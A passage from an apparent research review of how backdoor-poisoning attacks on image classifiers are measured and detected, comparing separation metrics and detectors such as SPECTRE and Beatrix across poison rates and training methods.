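|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | Tiny ImageNet, 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.347 | 0.049 |
| BppAttack | Imagenette, 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.227 | 0.040 |
| Adap-Patch | Imagenette, 0.3% | 0.6% | −0.046 | 0.106 |
| Adap-Patch | CIFAR-10, 5% | 30.1% | 0.254 | 0.765 |
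| Adap-Patch | CIFAR-10, 0.3% | 92.2% | 0.050 | 1.91 |

When the trigger has almost no effect, DSWD is close to zero, but the silhouette can stay well above zero. This is probably because a network that has not learned the trigger still represents a poisoned airplane as an airplane, even though it is labelled as a bird. For Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, the network with the weaker backdoor has the higher silhouette.

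When Tajalli and colleagues removed the 15 of 76 configurations with an attack success rate below 60%, the average rank correlation between silhouette, CDBI and DSWD fell from 0.57 to 0.44. Many failed attacks score low on all three measures, so including them overstates how well the measures agree on working backdoors. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 95% interval after filtering, 0.29 to 0.54, overlaps considerably with the interval before filtering.

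The ranking of attacks by silhouette and DSWD combined hardly changed after filtering. Its Kendall's τ with the unfiltered ranking was 0.96 at a 60% threshold and 0.91 at 80%. Adap-Patch had the lowest separation throughout, but only two of its eight configurations passed the 60% threshold and only one passed 80%. The retraining runs described earlier support this result, since their silhouettes were low and their success rate never fell below 71.5%.

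Filtering by success also changes which attacks are included in an average. All eight BadNets configurations met the 80% threshold, but only one configuration of Grond, a clean-label attack, did. Guo and colleagues include only attacks with a success rate above 90%, so their averages at low values of ε may mainly describe attacks that need little poison. This filter is reasonable for testing a detector, but a trend across poison rates could then come from a change in which attacks are included.

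Attacks that pass a success-rate threshold can still differ in strength. All five WaNet training runs would pass a 60% threshold, although their success rates ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. A measure that combines each channel's response to the trigger with its influence on the output was 5.5 and 6.6 in the two runs with weaker backdoors, and 8.9 to 9.6 in the others.

Using fewer poisoned images doesn't necessarily hide a working backdoor. With 50 poisoned images, Qi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 93.9% for TaCT, and SPECTRE removed every poisoned image. For Blend, the success rate was 69.7%, and SPECTRE removed 84.0% of the poisoned images. SPECTRE found almost none of the poisoned images for Adap-Blend, but that attack's success rate was only 18.1%.

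### Backdoor strength and detection

Zhang and colleagues compared detection with backdoor strength, which they measured as the average trigger-activated change in the two most affected channels. Across several attacks, detectors and poison rates from 0.5% to 5% on CIFAR-10, strength and detection AUROC correlated at 0.71, so strength accounts for about half the variation in AUROC. In one comparison, average AUROC fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7 when they reduced the poison rate from 5% to 1% and made a blended trigger fainter.

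This correlation doesn't isolate the effect of strength, because the poison rate also changes ε, which affects several detectors directly. Strength also doesn't always fall when the poison rate falls, as Tajalli and colleagues found with BadNets.

Better evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who kept the poisoned data the same but changed the training. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The new training increased the trigger's effect on the channels most involved in the backdoor, and the silhouette score rose from 0.19 to 0.32 for BadNets and from 0.28 to 0.54 for SSBA. Because it also spread clean samples more widely, they added a rescaling step similar to whitening. The table shows the share of poisoned images that two detectors caught at a 5% poison rate.

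| Detector and attack | Ordinary training | Rescaling only | New training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures, BadNets | 70.8% | 72.8% | 86.0% | 92.3% |
| Spectral Signatures, Blend | 32.9% | 60.4% | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| Beatrix, BadNets | 56.6% | 67.0% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Beatrix, Blend | 5.0% | 27.1% | 79.8% | 99.8% |

With ε unchanged, the new training helped more than rescaling in every row. Detection therefore depends on what the network learns as well as on the counts, although the new training may do more than strengthen the backdoor. The new training couldn't compensate when the network had barely learned the backdoor. At a 0.1% poison rate, the average attack success rate was 31.8%, and even with the new training the detectors caught less than 60% of the poisoned samples on average.

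### Which samples enter the measurement

Tajalli and colleagues compute silhouettes on training images, but DSWD values and success rates on test images, where the trigger may be stronger. For Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance between a clean image and its triggered version is 2.06 in training and 6.77 at test time. Even with the same trigger, training images could separate differently from test images because the network has been fitted to the training images directly.

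An attack's success rate depends on the test trigger as well as the network. When Qi and colleagues tried several test triggers on Adap-Patch, the success rate ranged from 25.6% to 97.5%. The choice of test trigger does not affect the training images or their silhouette score, but it can determine whether the attack passes a filter that requires a success rate of at least 60%.

The result also depends on the proportion of poisoned images in the evaluation sample. If an evaluator picks 150 clean images to match 150 poisoned ones, ε rises from 2.9% to 50%. In the first table, this change lets k-means isolate the poison and reduces the spectral score to chance. Balanced samples work for measuring how far apart known groups are, but a test of what a defender could find should keep the natural proportions.

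Some attacks also add the trigger to images that keep their correct labels. Qi and colleagues don't count these as poisoned. They give every attack in their main comparison 150 mislabelled images, but Adap-Blend has another 150 with correct labels, so its poison rate is 0.3% or 0.6% depending on the definition. If the correctly labelled images come evenly from all ten classes, about 15 belong to the target class. Treating these 15 as clean means that any a detector flags count as false alarms, while treating them as poisoned adds images of real target-class objects to the poisoned group. Leaving them out of the comparison between clean and poisoned samples and reporting them separately avoids both problems.

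Qi and colleagues also gave the ordinary attacks 300 triggered images in total, to check whether their definition had favoured the attacks designed to reduce separation. SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of the mislabelled images in each attack.
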